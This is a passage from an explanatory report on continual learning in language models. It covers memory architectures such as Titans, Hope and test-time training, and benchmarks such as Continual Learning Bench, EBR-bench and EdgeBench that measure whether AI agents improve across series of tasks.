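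The models were small and read at most 512 tokens at a time, so the experiments don't test performance on the very long texts for which Google designed Titans. In one experiment directly relevant to continual learning, Di Nepi and colleagues froze everything except the memory and let it keep updating. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further updates slowly lowered it. They suggest that the frozen parts may have been unable to use what the memory had stored.

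### Hope and layers that change at different speeds

*Nested Learning*, from a Google team that includes all three Titans researchers, observes that a standard model adapts at only two speeds. Attention responds to every new token, while the feed-forward layers, which hold much of the knowledge from training, never change after release. The paper proposes a range of speeds in between, which it calls a continuum memory system.

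The system replaces each feed-forward layer with a chain of several layers, each of which accumulates its weight changes and applies them at its own interval. With intervals of 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, for example, the fastest layer changes 16 times over 8,192 tokens, the middle one four times and the slowest once. The fast layer can adapt to the current page, while the slow one keeps what many pages have in common. If new text overwrites something in the fast layer, a slower layer may still hold it, and in some versions of the design that knowledge can be transferred back to the fast layer. The design resembles the division of labour between the hippocampus and the neocortex, but with more than two stages.

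The prototype, Hope, combines this system with a modified Titans memory. The rules for turning tokens into keys and values stay fixed after training in Titans, but in Hope they also change as the model processes text. Hope's memory also generates its own target values.

The researchers trained versions of Hope with 760 million and 1.3 billion weights. The larger one had a perplexity of 14.4 on Wikipedia text, compared with 15.6 for Titans and 17.9 for a standard model. It averaged 58.0% on a set of common-sense reasoning tests, while Titans averaged 56.8% and the standard model 53.4%. Removing the layers with different speeds raised language-modelling perplexity from 12.2 to 13.0 and lowered reasoning accuracy by less than one point, so these layers account for only part of the improvement.

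This time the needle-in-a-haystack tests included a standard model. The table gives the percentage of items each model found in texts of 16,000 tokens. Hope-Attention is a variant that keeps full attention and adds the layers with different speeds.

| Model | Passkey | Number | Long random code | One of several similar items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 79.8 | 94.2 | 40.8 | 61.4 |
| Hope-Attention | 100 | 94.4 | 42.4 | 60.8 |
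| Titans | 100 | 75.4 | 21.2 | 8.2 |
| Hope | 100 | 78.2 | 24.8 | 14.8 |

Hope beat Titans on every harder task but fell far behind the models with full attention, especially when the text contained several similar items. A compressed memory has to mix such items together, while attention can look each one up. Hope has an advantage in tasks that require tracking a changing state. It scored 100% at identifying whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, while the standard model scored at most 46%.

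#### Two continual-learning tests

For tests closer to continual learning, the researchers converted two existing Llama 3 models, with about 3 billion and 8 billion weights, so that their feed-forward layers updated at different speeds. They then trained both on a further 15 billion tokens. In one set of tests, the models sorted texts into a growing list of categories, such as 77 kinds of question that bank customers ask. The converted models were more accurate than in-context learning, elastic weight consolidation and a method that relies on a separate learner.

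In the other test, a model received materials on Manchu and Kalamang, two languages it could barely translate beforehand, and then translated phrases from them into English. Ordinary in-context learning worked reasonably well when the model received materials on one language at a time, but when it received both in sequence, its translations were almost as poor as before. With three extra levels of memory, Hope nearly matched the results that in-context learning achieved with a single language.

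This is the most encouraging result for continual learning, since the model learned two languages in sequence and kept most of both. But two languages make a very short sequence, and the model learned them in context. The paper says that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general, and describes it as a natural result of compressing information into a limited space.

### Training on the text as the model reads it

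Titans trains its memory to match keys with values. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, instead continue the model's original training to predict the next token. After every 1,000 tokens or so, the model takes a training step on the text it has just read. Attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens, so the model can retain older information only in its updated weights.

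They give the analogy of a student's first lecture on machine learning. Years later, the student has forgotten the lecturer's first word but still benefits from the intuition. The aim is to keep what helps with understanding later text, even if the exact wording is lost.

An ordinary model isn't prepared for this, because its original training assumed that its weights would stay fixed. The researchers therefore train it to learn well:

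1. The model reads a training text and updates some of its weights after each batch of tokens.
2. The training procedure measures its prediction errors over the whole text, including the effect of those updates.
3. It then adjusts the starting weights so that the same process would produce smaller errors.

In a toy experiment with a model that had no attention, updating barely helped without this preparation. With it, the model predicted text almost as well as one with full attention.

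The updates change only the last quarter of the network. Each part they change also has an extra feed-forward layer that stays fixed, to protect knowledge from the original training.

Tandon and colleagues tested models with 125 million to 3 billion weights against six alternatives. With 128,000 tokens of context, the largest model predicted the text of books slightly better than a model with full attention, and processed it 2.7 times as fast on the same chip. A model limited to the latest 8,000 tokens, without the updates, did comparatively worse as texts grew longer, so the updated weights clearly held useful information. But most of the advantage over full attention came early in the text, and some of it appeared before the first update. The researchers think this is because the starting weights only have to suit the beginning of a text, while fixed weights have to suit all of it.

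The model did poorly when it had to find an exact item. The table shows how often the 3-billion-weight models found a hidden passkey and what share of the text the latest 8,000 tokens make up.

| Length of text | Share still within reach of attention | With updates | Without updates | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 100% |
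| 32,000 | 25% | 24% | 26% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 13% | 13% | 100% |
| 128,000 | 6.25% | 6% | 7% | 99% |

The success rate almost exactly follows the share of the text that attention could still reach. The model apparently found the passkey when it was in the recent text and almost never recovered it from the changed weights. In the terms of *A Definition of AGI*, such a memory might help with remembering the gist of a story but would be unreliable for remembering a phone number.

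These results are hard to reconcile with those for Titans. Tandon and colleagues also tested an updating memory that stores keys and values, which they describe as built similarly to those of Titans and Hope. It found the passkey in 43% of texts of 16,000 tokens, while Behrouz and colleagues reported at least 96% for every version of Titans. The models differed in size, training and design, and Tandon and colleagues didn't test Titans itself. They have published their code and datasets, which should make a direct comparison easier.

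Training also took 3.4 times as long as it did for a standard model on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most of the training. The researchers suggest starting from an existing model to shorten training, but they haven't tried it.

### After the session ends

*ATLAS* (2025), a paper on a related design, says learning typically doesn't carry over to a new context once the memory has been cleared, so it prefers the term "test time memorization" to "test time training". *Nested Learning* goes further and classes both as forms of in-context learning. If the software clears the memory after Monday's session, the model won't have the analyst's correction on Friday.

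Developers could save the changed weights instead of resetting them. Tandon and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot learned from a video stream of its workspace and improved much more when its weights were not reset. Saving a language model's changed weights would take far more space than saving a line in a notes file. About 88 million of the 760 million weights in Tandon and colleagues' model change during reading, so saving them at two bytes each would take about 176 megabytes per user.

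None of the Titans, Hope or end-to-end experiments measures what a model remembers in a later session. Some of them do use an impressive amount of text. At the reading speed assumed earlier, 128,000 tokens is less than a day's reading, but 10 million would take a person about three months of full-time work. *Nested Learning* reports that Hope did well on BABILong at that length after fine-tuning on the task, and that its performance can drop sharply without it. Finding facts in 10 million tokens is very different from spending three months in a job, where a person acts, sees the result and tries again. The experiments don't test skill gained through such practice.

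The tested versions of Titans and Hope are also small. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet are simpler, related designs. According to Tandon and colleagues, developers have tested both at large scale, Mamba 2 in a model called Nemotron-H and Gated DeltaNet in Kimi Linear. These models show that an updating memory can work at that scale, but the memory compresses the current context and does not by itself retain information between sessions.

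Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI technology at IBM, told the company's online publication, IBM Think, that Hope's results don't resolve forgetting but could be a step towards models that learn with their users. He also said that fixed weights help people trust a system: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." A model that kept learning would lose that assurance and could behave differently for each user.

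## Benchmarks of improvement across a sequence of tasks

If an assistant learns on the job, its fiftieth sales report should be better than its first. Ordinary benchmarks can't detect this kind of improvement because testers start a new session for each task, so the system can't draw on earlier ones. Memory tests come a little closer. LoCoMo, for example, tests whether a system can answer questions about long earlier conversations. But an assistant could remember every correction its user had made and still write a poor report.

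Several research groups have therefore built benchmarks in which a system works through a series of related tasks and can keep what it learns along the way.

### Gain over a stateless baseline

A rising score doesn't prove that a system is learning, because the later tasks may be easier. Testers can check this by running the same system on the same tasks and wiping its memory before each one. That score is the stateless baseline, and the gain is the score with memory minus this baseline. In the following example, each task is worth up to one point.

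| Task | With memory | Stateless | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| **Mean** | **0.375** | **0.25** | **0.125** |

With memory, the score rises by 0.35 between the first task and the last. Without memory, it rises by 0.10, so the last task was a little easier. Experience accounts for the remaining 0.25. Over the whole series, the system has a gain of 0.125.

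A stronger model might score 0.60 on every task with or without memory. Its gain would be zero, but most users would prefer it to a system that learns but averages 0.375. Over a longer series they might prefer the system that learns, since it had already reached 0.55 by the fourth task. A benchmark therefore needs to report both the score and the gain.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, apply this measure to six very different tasks, including poker and sales forecasting. To put the results on one scale, they divide each gain by the largest gain the system could have made:

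normalised gain = (mean score with memory − mean stateless score) / (maximum score − mean stateless score)

The system in the example could have gained at most 0.75, so its normalised gain is 0.125 / 0.75, or about 17%. Education researchers have used the same idea to compare how much students learn in different physics courses.

The benchmark also reports a normalised reward, which replaces the system's own baseline with the stateless score of GPT-5.4. This reward measures how well the system did, whether through learning or existing ability. A negative reward means the system did worse with memory than GPT-5.4 did without it.

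### Six tasks with hidden patterns

Asawa and colleagues designed six tasks to test whether a model improves across a sequence. Each task has a pattern that runs through the whole series, which a model can't know from its training but can discover along the way. Researchers can't build such a test by stringing together questions from existing benchmarks, because answering one of those questions rarely helps with the next.

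| Task | Length | What a system can learn | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database Exploration | 40 questions | How an unfamiliar database labels and stores its contents | Correct answers after few queries |
| Codebase Adaptation | 19 bugs in two Python projects | Where the important code and tests are | Working repairs in few steps |
| Blind Spectrum Monitoring | 90 radio scans | Which channels have transmitters, including silent ones | An accurate map of occupied channels |
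| Cohort Studies | 20 sets of patient data | What affects survival in a fictional disease | Better estimates than the study's average |
| Exploitable Poker | 120 hands | The fixed strategies of three opponents | Large winnings |
| Sales Prediction | 12 yearly forecasts | How sales grow at three furniture shops | Accurate five-year forecasts |

In Database Exploration, a system answers questions about Amazon product reviews and may make up to 15 exploratory queries for each. A wrong answer scores 0, and a correct answer scores less the more queries the system makes. The researchers gave the tables and columns obscure names, and stored prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. One question is how many electronics purchases were verified. A system that has already found the right table and column needs one query and scores 1 − 1/15, or 0.93. A system that has to find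 them again might need three queries and score 0.80.

After question 20, the database changes. For example, a new column holds the updated prices for electronics, while the old column remains. A system that relies on its earlier knowledge will get some answers wrong, so the task also tests whether it can replace outdated facts.

Two of the researchers checked each task, and then two or three specialists in the field judged whether it was realistic and whether experience should improve performance on it. Each specialist spent about two hours on each round of review.

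### Results for twelve systems

Asawa and colleagues tested five models with several ways of carrying information from one problem to the next:

- Full context keeps the whole history in the context window, shortening it only if it no longer fits.
- Notepad has the model maintain its own notes, which the software adds to the context at each step.
- Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant ones at each step.
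- ACE maintains a "playbook" of lessons and updates it after each problem.
- Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, keep one long conversation and compress it as it grows.

The data company Snorkel AI helped develop the benchmark and publishes its leaderboard. On 25 November 2026, the company's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed the twelve systems from the paper, with somewhat different scores. The table gives both sets of scores as percentages, along with the cost of one run through all six tasks.

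| System | Reward, paper | Gain, paper | Reward, leaderboard | Gain, leaderboard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 | 19.6 | 24.1 | $30 |
| Full context, GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 18.9 | 18.9 | $18 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9 | 18.5 | 24.1 | $39 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 | 14.8 | 22.4 | $18 |
| Full context, Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 | 19.5 | 18.3 | 19.5 | $50 |
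| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 10.4 | 15.6 | $14 |
| Full context, Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 | 16.4 | 9.2 | 15.5 | $8 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 14.6 | 5.7 | 12.0 | $27 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 7.7 | $63 |
| Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 | 13.2 | 18.2 | $32 |
| Notepad, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2 | 9.4 | 0.3 | 8.1 | $13 |
| Full context, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 | 6.2 | −7.6 | 3.6 | $15 |

All twelve systems improved with experience on average, so a model with frozen weights can learn something over a series of tasks. The best system achieved about a quarter of the possible gain.

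That fraction is hard to interpret because nobody could achieve a perfect score. In Database Exploration, that would require answering every question correctly without making any queries, even the first question, when the database is unfamiliar. Snorkel AI was still working on measurements of human performance for some of the tasks. Until those exist, it's unclear whether a gain of 25% is far below what a person would achieve or fairly close to it.

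The results also cover models released between December 2025 and April 2026. By November 2026, Snorkel AI listed GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on several of its other benchmarks, but not this one.

### Whether the full history beats a memory system

The paper's main finding is that keeping the full history in context works better than systems designed to manage memory. The comparison is fairest when both methods use the same model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, full context produced a gain of 25.4% and the notepad produced 18.2%, a difference larger than the paper's margins of error.

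With GPT-5.4, the result depends on the memory system. The following table converts Asawa and colleagues' raw scores into normalised gains for each task.

| Task | Full context | Mem0 | Notepad | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum monitoring | 38% | 20% | 17% | 0% |
| Codebase | 7% | 27% | 6% | 18% |
| Cohort studies | −2% | −3% | −48% | 13% |
| Database | 24% | 36% | 19% | 7% |
| Poker | −4% | −2% | 0% | 0% |
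| Sales prediction | 57% | 42% | 53% | 13% |
| **Mean** | **20%** | **20%** | **8%** | **9%** |

Mem0 learned as much as full context. Its reward was five points lower, but the margins of error overlap widely, and its gain on the November leaderboard is higher. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did slightly better than full context on both measures. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that memory systems often do no better than keeping everything in context, and some do worse.

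The notepad's poor average with GPT-5.4 comes largely from one task, Cohort Studies. The highest achievable score there is only 0.162, and the system scored about 0.069 without memory. The notes lowered its score by 0.045, which counts as a loss of 48% because the change is measured against the small gap between those two scores. Over the other five tasks, the notepad had a mean gain of 19%, compared with 24% for full context.

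The margins of error for the gain from memory are probably too narrow as well, because they leave out the uncertainty in the baseline. The researchers ran nearly every system five times with memory but only once without it. This matters most in poker, where luck in a few hands can change the total.

Full context has an advantage in a short series because the model can consult the original record of every earlier problem. A memory system has to select what to save before it receives the later problems that might require it. By the end of the spectrum task, a system needs to list 13 channels at once, but Mem0 retrieves only ten memories at a time, which may explain why it did less well there. Mem0 did better than full context in the database task, where two or three remembered facts can be enough to answer a question.

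Full context would lose this advantage if the history no longer fit in the window, and its cost rises as the history grows. But memory systems didn't reliably save money in these tests. ACE was the most expensive system, at $63 a run, while full context with the small Gemini 3 Flash model cost $8 and had nearly twice ACE's gain.

### Where the gains came from

The best system, full context with Sonnet 4.6, had an average gain of 25%, but its gains varied widely between tasks. It gained 71% in sales prediction, between 23% and 25% in the database, spectrum and codebase tasks, 7% in cohort studies and 3% in poker. Sales prediction accounts for nearly half of the average.

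In that task, the system gets one shop's sales for the past year, and the retailer deletes older data. A system with memory can save each year's figures, so by the fourth forecast it has several years of data instead of one. It also keeps its other files between forecasts, including any forecasting programs it has written. Much of the gain may therefore come from having more data rather than better forecasting skill. Similarly, a system can do well at spectrum monitoring by keeping a list of channels it has already encountered.

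In the poker task, a system must work out how its opponent plays and exploit any weaknesses. One opponent, for example, calls every bet, so bluffing is useless and large bets with strong hands are profitable. An expert who knew each opponent's strategy would win about 9.5 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). The full-context system with Sonnet won 2.8 big blinds per hand with memory and 2.6 without it. Five of the twelve systems won less with memory than without it.

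Cohort Studies is harder still because the system receives no score after each study, and every study uses its own names for the variables and recruits an unrepresentative group of patients. Seven of the twelve systems did worse with memory than without it. The specialists had judged the pattern learnable, but none of the systems made much use of it.

These differences suggest that current systems benefit more from keeping information than from inferring a strategy. In the example of the analyst's reports, this would mean they are better at remembering to give sums in thousands of euros than at working out what makes a report useful to her. Six tasks are too few to establish that this holds generally.

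### How experience can do harm

Asawa and colleagues describe several ways in which systems misused their experience. Some overreacted to the latest result. One system that forecast sales adjusted to each new year and neglected the long-run trend. In one forecast it concluded that it had overestimated demand in New York, so it predicted flat sales of about 228 king-size bed frames a year. A year later it concluded that it had underestimated demand for the same product, and predicted that sales would grow from 321 to 580 within five years.

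Other systems had the right information but didn't apply it. By the fifteenth set of patient data, one system had seen studies that recorded family history and several medical tests. The new data lacked these measurements, so the system had to use what it had learned earlier to estimate survival for 28 of the 36 patient groups. Instead, it decided that those groups "don't apply here" and submitted the same figures for all of them. Its score was almost exactly what guessing the average would earn.

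Systems also held on to early mistakes in the database task, even after feedback that their answers were wrong. Keeping notes sometimes made a system worse at something it could already do. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds over 120 hands of poker without memory, but only 115 when it kept notes about earlier hands.

Such harm resembles the interference that occurs when a network trains on something new, although here the weights never change. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) argue in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* that external memory doesn't avoid the trade-off between stability and plasticity, because old and new experiences compete for limited room in the context whenever the software searches the memory.

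In an experiment in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), agents repaired code over 12 rounds and saved useful skills as they went. The researchers kept the saved skills the same and changed only which later tasks could retrieve them. This change alone determined whether a skill that helped with one kind of repair raised or lowered overall performance. Similarly, a note saying "table first, sums in thousands of euros" could make a response worse if the software retrieved it when the analyst asked for a condolence letter.

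Asawa and colleagues also tried to separate retention from adaptation. Most of their tasks change partway through, for example when a new poker opponent arrives. They measure stability as the gain on the first problem after each change, when only earlier experience can help, and plasticity as the gain on the problems that follow. Full context and Claude Code adapted quickly, while Sonnet with a notepad carried knowledge across changes best. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with full context, carried over almost nothing.

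The stability results are based on very few problems. The poker task has five stages, so only five of the 120 hands count towards stability, and the system has no earlier experience to use on the first of those five.

### Controlling which tasks are related

A low gain can mean that a system failed to learn, or that the earlier tasks contained nothing useful for the later ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations using two kinds of task series. A controlled series is designed so that some of the solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier tasks can be reused in later ones. A naive series combines tasks without ensuring that they have anything in common.

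A controlled series for the analyst's assistant might begin with one task to convert regional sales into euros and another to find faulty figures, followed by a third that requires both. If the assistant does no better on the third task than it would have done without the first two, its memory has failed. The same result across three unrelated reports wouldn't support that conclusion.

Shu and colleagues measure plasticity, meaning how much earlier experience helps with later tasks in the series, and check whether the memory stays useful without causing interference. They use tasks held out of the series to test whether the lessons generalise. The experiments cover programming, online research and language reasoning, and compare memory designs that leave the model's weights unchanged. One design, MemProbe, stores past interactions and the insights and skills drawn from them, and filters out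 experiences that seem unreliable.

The memory designs were hard to tell apart on the naive series but differed more clearly in plasticity on the controlled series. On the naive series and the held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made performance worse. A product that performs well on a carefully linked series might therefore disappoint a user whose requests vary from day to day.

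Asawa and colleagues designed all six of their tasks so that experience would be useful, which makes the tasks good at detecting learning. For the same reason, the gains don't predict how much the same systems would improve in an ordinary job, where some days have little in common with the days before.

### Newer models on linked work assignments

*Continual Learning Exam* provides results for more recent models. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments each, covering 89 jobs. In one series, an engineer's team uses an old version of a computer chip design. The first assignment is to list the later bug fixes that affect the team's chips. The other assignments use that list to test and repair the design, and finally to write a notice for customers.

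A system must pass each assignment to reach the next, and it passes only if it satisfies every item on a checklist, 27 on average. The model's weights stay fixed, but the harness can keep notes throughout. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, passed 42% of the assignments with one attempt at each. When the researchers told it which part of its work had failed and allowed a second attempt, it passed 48% and completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 series. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, passed 33% when allowed a second attempt.

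These scores measure how well the systems did connected work, but they don't isolate learning. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that isolating it would require running the same systems with their memories reset before each series. Without that baseline, a strong model that learned nothing could outscore a weaker one that learned a great deal. Gains on the second attempt don't isolate learning either, because they combine the effect of learning from feedback with that of having another try.

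The choice of harness made a large difference. Given a second attempt, the same six models passed an average of 28% of assignments with a harness called Hermes-Agent, compared with 17% with another, OpenClaw. Better memory might account for some of the gap, but a harness also controls how a model uses its tools.

Two other recent benchmarks use different kinds of tasks. In *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), agents complete two basic tasks in a simulated environment, then try a harder one that builds on them. It also tests agents on the harder task without the preparation, much like a stateless baseline. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), each task is a small machine-learning research project in which the agent forms hypotheses, runs experiments and picks its best solution. The researchers examine whether earlier projects change where an agent starts and what it explores, as well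 as its final result.

### A similar name for a different test

Asawa and his co-authors shorten the name of their benchmark to CL-Bench, which is easy to confuse with CL-bench, a different benchmark in which "CL" stands for context learning. According to *Continual Learning Exam*, CL-bench supplies new knowledge in the context and tests whether a model can acquire and apply it. This knowledge may be a set of rules, a procedure or data from which the model has to infer a pattern.

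A good result on that test means a model can learn from a manual in its context. That ability is useful for continual learning, since a system that relies on notes has to understand them when they return to its context. But the test doesn't require the model to decide what to save, find it later or improve from one task to the next, so a model with frozen weights and no memory between sessions could get full marks.

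### Short series and frozen weights

The longest series in Continual Learning Bench has 120 hands of poker, and the shortest has 12 forecasts. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments may last much longer, but longer tests cost more and are harder to validate. A human editor who improves over a year may handle hundreds of pieces of work. A dozen forecasts are too few to show whether a system would keep improving for that long, plateau, or slowly fill its notes with mistakes.

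The results also don't show whether updating the weights would work better. Asawa and colleagues tested only systems that keep information in the context or in external memory, although their rules allow any method and they hope others will submit systems that update weights. *AGENTCL* and *Continual Learning Exam* likewise kept the weights fixed. Methods such as self-distillation, which did well when a model learned three skills in sequence, have not yet been compared with a notes file on the same series of tasks.

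A gain on these benchmarks also does not imply long-term memory storage as *A Definition of AGI* describes it. That definition's memory test takes place in a new session, so the top-ranked system, which keeps its earlier work in the context window throughout the series, would score zero.

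## Tests of repeated practice and long runs in one environment

A direct way to test whether a system improves with practice is to have it repeat a task many times. Two groups published such tests in July 2026, with seemingly contradictory results. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found no improvement when models replayed a board game up to 30 times. Researchers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, found that agents kept improving at difficult tasks for up to 72 hours. The models' weights stayed fixed in both tests. By October, newer models had begun to improve at the board game too.

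### Thirty playthroughs of a board game

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses the card-based game Earthborne Rangers. The player explores a wilderness, overcomes obstacles and tries to complete 21 objectives. Epoch AI wanted an obscure game so that models would know little about it from training, and one with little spatial reasoning so that poor vision wouldn't hold them back. A person takes two to four hours to play the part of the game used in the benchmark, and may need dozens of playthroughs to master it.

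Each model played 10 or 30 times. It had the rulebook, a database of cards and a map, and its instructions encouraged it to take notes. Only the final fifth of the playthroughs counted, so a model with 30 could use the first 24 to experiment. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over the series, and all stayed far below an expert's score of 20. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those of a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

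The models' main tactical mistakes involved fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the in-game day ends when the deck runs out. A player who takes less fatigue therefore has more time to complete objectives.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

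These figures are consistent with a 24-card deck that loses one card a round in ordinary play, plus any that fatigue removes. The two models lose 2.1 cards a round to fatigue, so their decks last 24 / (1 + 2.1) = 7.7 rounds, about half as many as the expert's. The expert deals with hostile animals and obstacles, using few resources, before pursuing an objective, while the models often went straight for the objective and took the damage.

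The models also experimented very little. Players choose a deck before each playthrough, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Even a coarse classification gives 32 kinds of deck, yet every model used a single kind in at least half of its practice games. Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter as many kinds as the older Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.2. Better memory wouldn't fix this, because a model has no results to record for decks it has never played.

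To find out whether poor notes were the problem, Epoch AI gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. Scores rose by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, which suggested that the models had trouble both working out good advice and applying it. Epoch AI later wrote a guide that recommended a particular deck and listed the steps to take, and scores rose further. The small effect in July was therefore partly due to the first guide, although following a list of steps requires much less understanding of the game.

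The July results had other weaknesses. The expert score came from one player's recollection of a near-perfect playthrough, and the estimates for the models were noisy. Epoch AI also used a simple harness, although brief experiments with Claude Code, Codex and tools for running code didn't significantly improve play.

### Half a day or more on a single task

At ByteDance, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built *EdgeBench*, a set of 134 tasks in science, software engineering, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. The tasks would take human experts an average of 57 hours, and agents get at least 12. In one task, the agent must reproduce the published analysis of the first gravitational wave detected, starting from the detectors' data.

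Agents can test their work as often as they like. They can also submit it to a hidden judge, a separate program that returns scores or comments, then revise and resubmit it. Five models attempted each task three times for 12 hours. Opus 4.8 did best, averaging 39.0 out of 100 after two hours and 51.3 after 12 hours. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worst, averaging 23.3 after two hours and 31.0 after 12 hours.

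These are best-so-far scores, so they can rise but never fall. Averaged over all the tasks, they follow what mathematicians call a log-sigmoid curve, which is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic scale:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time spent on the task, S_max is the score that the curve approaches, t_mid is the time taken to reach half of S_max, and β sets how steeply the score rises. If S_max is 60, t_mid is one hour and β is 1, the agent keeps improving but gains less with each extra hour, scoring 30 after one hour, 40 after two, 48 after four and 55 after twelve.

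The curve accounts for at least 99.7% of the variation in every model's average score over the 12 hours. When the researchers fitted it to the first 6.5 hours alone, it predicted the later scores with a typical error of less than one point. The longer runs included fewer tasks and models, with 80 tasks and four models for 28 hours, and only 18 tasks and two models for 72 hours.

Zhu and colleagues offer a theory of why the curve has this shape. They treat a task as a network of parts, each worth some points, in which finishing one part makes related parts easier. If x is the share of the points earned so far, progress follows

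dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

Progress is slow at first because few parts are finished and able to help with others. It is fastest in the middle and slows again when little is left to do. The logarithm comes from assuming that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching.

The data give this theory only modest support. Three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for the theory's curve. The smooth curve also appears only in the averages, while progress on individual tasks is irregular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps.

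#### Luck can produce the same curve

The log-sigmoid shape of a curve can't show that an agent has learned anything, because an agent that learns nothing can also produce it. Suppose an agent makes one attempt an hour, and each attempt is equally likely to get any score from 0 to 100. Its average score per attempt stays at 50, but its best score so far will average 50 after one attempt, 67 after two, 80 after four and 92 after twelve. After t attempts, this average is 100 / (1 + 1/t), which is the log-sigmoid with S_max = 100, t_mid = 1 and β = 1.

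Luck could raise a best-so-far score, so Zhu and colleagues ran a separate experiment to check. Opus 4.8 spent 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, either in one continuous run or in six two-hour runs that each started from scratch. The researchers counted only the best of the six short runs. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the best short runs 36.1, so repeated attempts alone don't explain the improvement.

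The 6.9-point difference is the strongest evidence of learning in *EdgeBench*, but part of it may come from the unfinished work that a continuous run keeps. An agent that has written half of a large program after two hours can continue from there, while a restarted agent has to write the first half again. The experiment doesn't separate this benefit from the benefit of keeping lessons.

In the gravitational-wave task, an agent running GPT-5.5 both searched by trial and error and learned from the judge's feedback. Its score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 224 submissions. Most of these were failed experiments, and only 27 raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. When the scores showed that its weakest part was the calculation of the source's speed and separation, the agent concentrated on that, and its score for that part rose from 64 to 89 in about an hour.

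Keeping more of the record in context also helped. With a context window of 1 million tokens instead of 200,000, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher on 42 tasks after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. It could save notes and files with either window, so these didn't fully replace the larger context.

#### What "learning speed" measures

*EdgeBench* also reports that agents' learning speed, defined as the average gain in score over two hours, doubles about every three months. The researchers used 18 tasks on which every model's first attempt scored about 7 out of 100, so that no model had a head start.

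This gain grew about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, doubling every 74 days on average. A line fitted to the two leading models at each release date gives a slower doubling time of about three months. Newer models didn't consistently submit work more often, but a larger share of their submissions raised their scores.

Models that do equally well on their first attempts may still have started with different abilities. For example, a newer model may be better at finding errors in a program, which would help it only once it had a program to repair. Learning speed is therefore partly a measure of general problem-solving ability. It also can't keep doubling on the same tasks for long, because the maximum score is 100.

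### Why the two results differ

Different scoring methods explain part of the apparent conflict between *EdgeBench* and EBR-bench. *EdgeBench* uses an agent's best result, while EBR-bench in July averaged the final playthroughs, so an early lucky game didn't count. If Epoch AI had plotted the best score so far, the models would probably have appeared to improve at the board game too.

The tasks also differ in what an agent can carry forward. In *EdgeBench*, the agent keeps working on the same program or proof, while in the board game it starts each playthrough from the beginning and keeps only the lessons from earlier ones. The game is closer to the work of the analyst's assistant, which has to write a new sales report each week rather than improve last week's.

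*EdgeBench* gives far more informative feedback than the Earthborne Rangers test, because an agent can submit work hundreds of times and learn which part is weakest. A model gets only 10 or 30 playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers, and a poor result could come from a bad deck, bad tactics or bad luck. The model also has to discover which achievements count as objectives.

A model's familiarity with the type of task probably matters too, because AI companies train models heavily on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI interprets its July result as evidence that models are still limited by what they were trained on, and thinks focused training might well improve their play. But unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because *EdgeBench* includes eight games in which each run is different, and the average score for those games also rose along the curve.

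A test in another game suggests that the way software handles notes can affect performance. In Cognizant's *Self-Improving Agent Networks Without Fine-Tuning* (2026), a group of agents ran a simulated amusement park seven times. After each run, software assessed their decisions and rewrote their strategy documents, keeping what had worked and rejecting what had failed. EBR-bench leaves these judgements to the model. The reward rose from 12,121 in the first run to 483,019 in the seventh. However, the figures come from Cognizant, which built the system, and one series of seven runs isn't enough to tell how much of the increase was luck.

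### Later results from the board game

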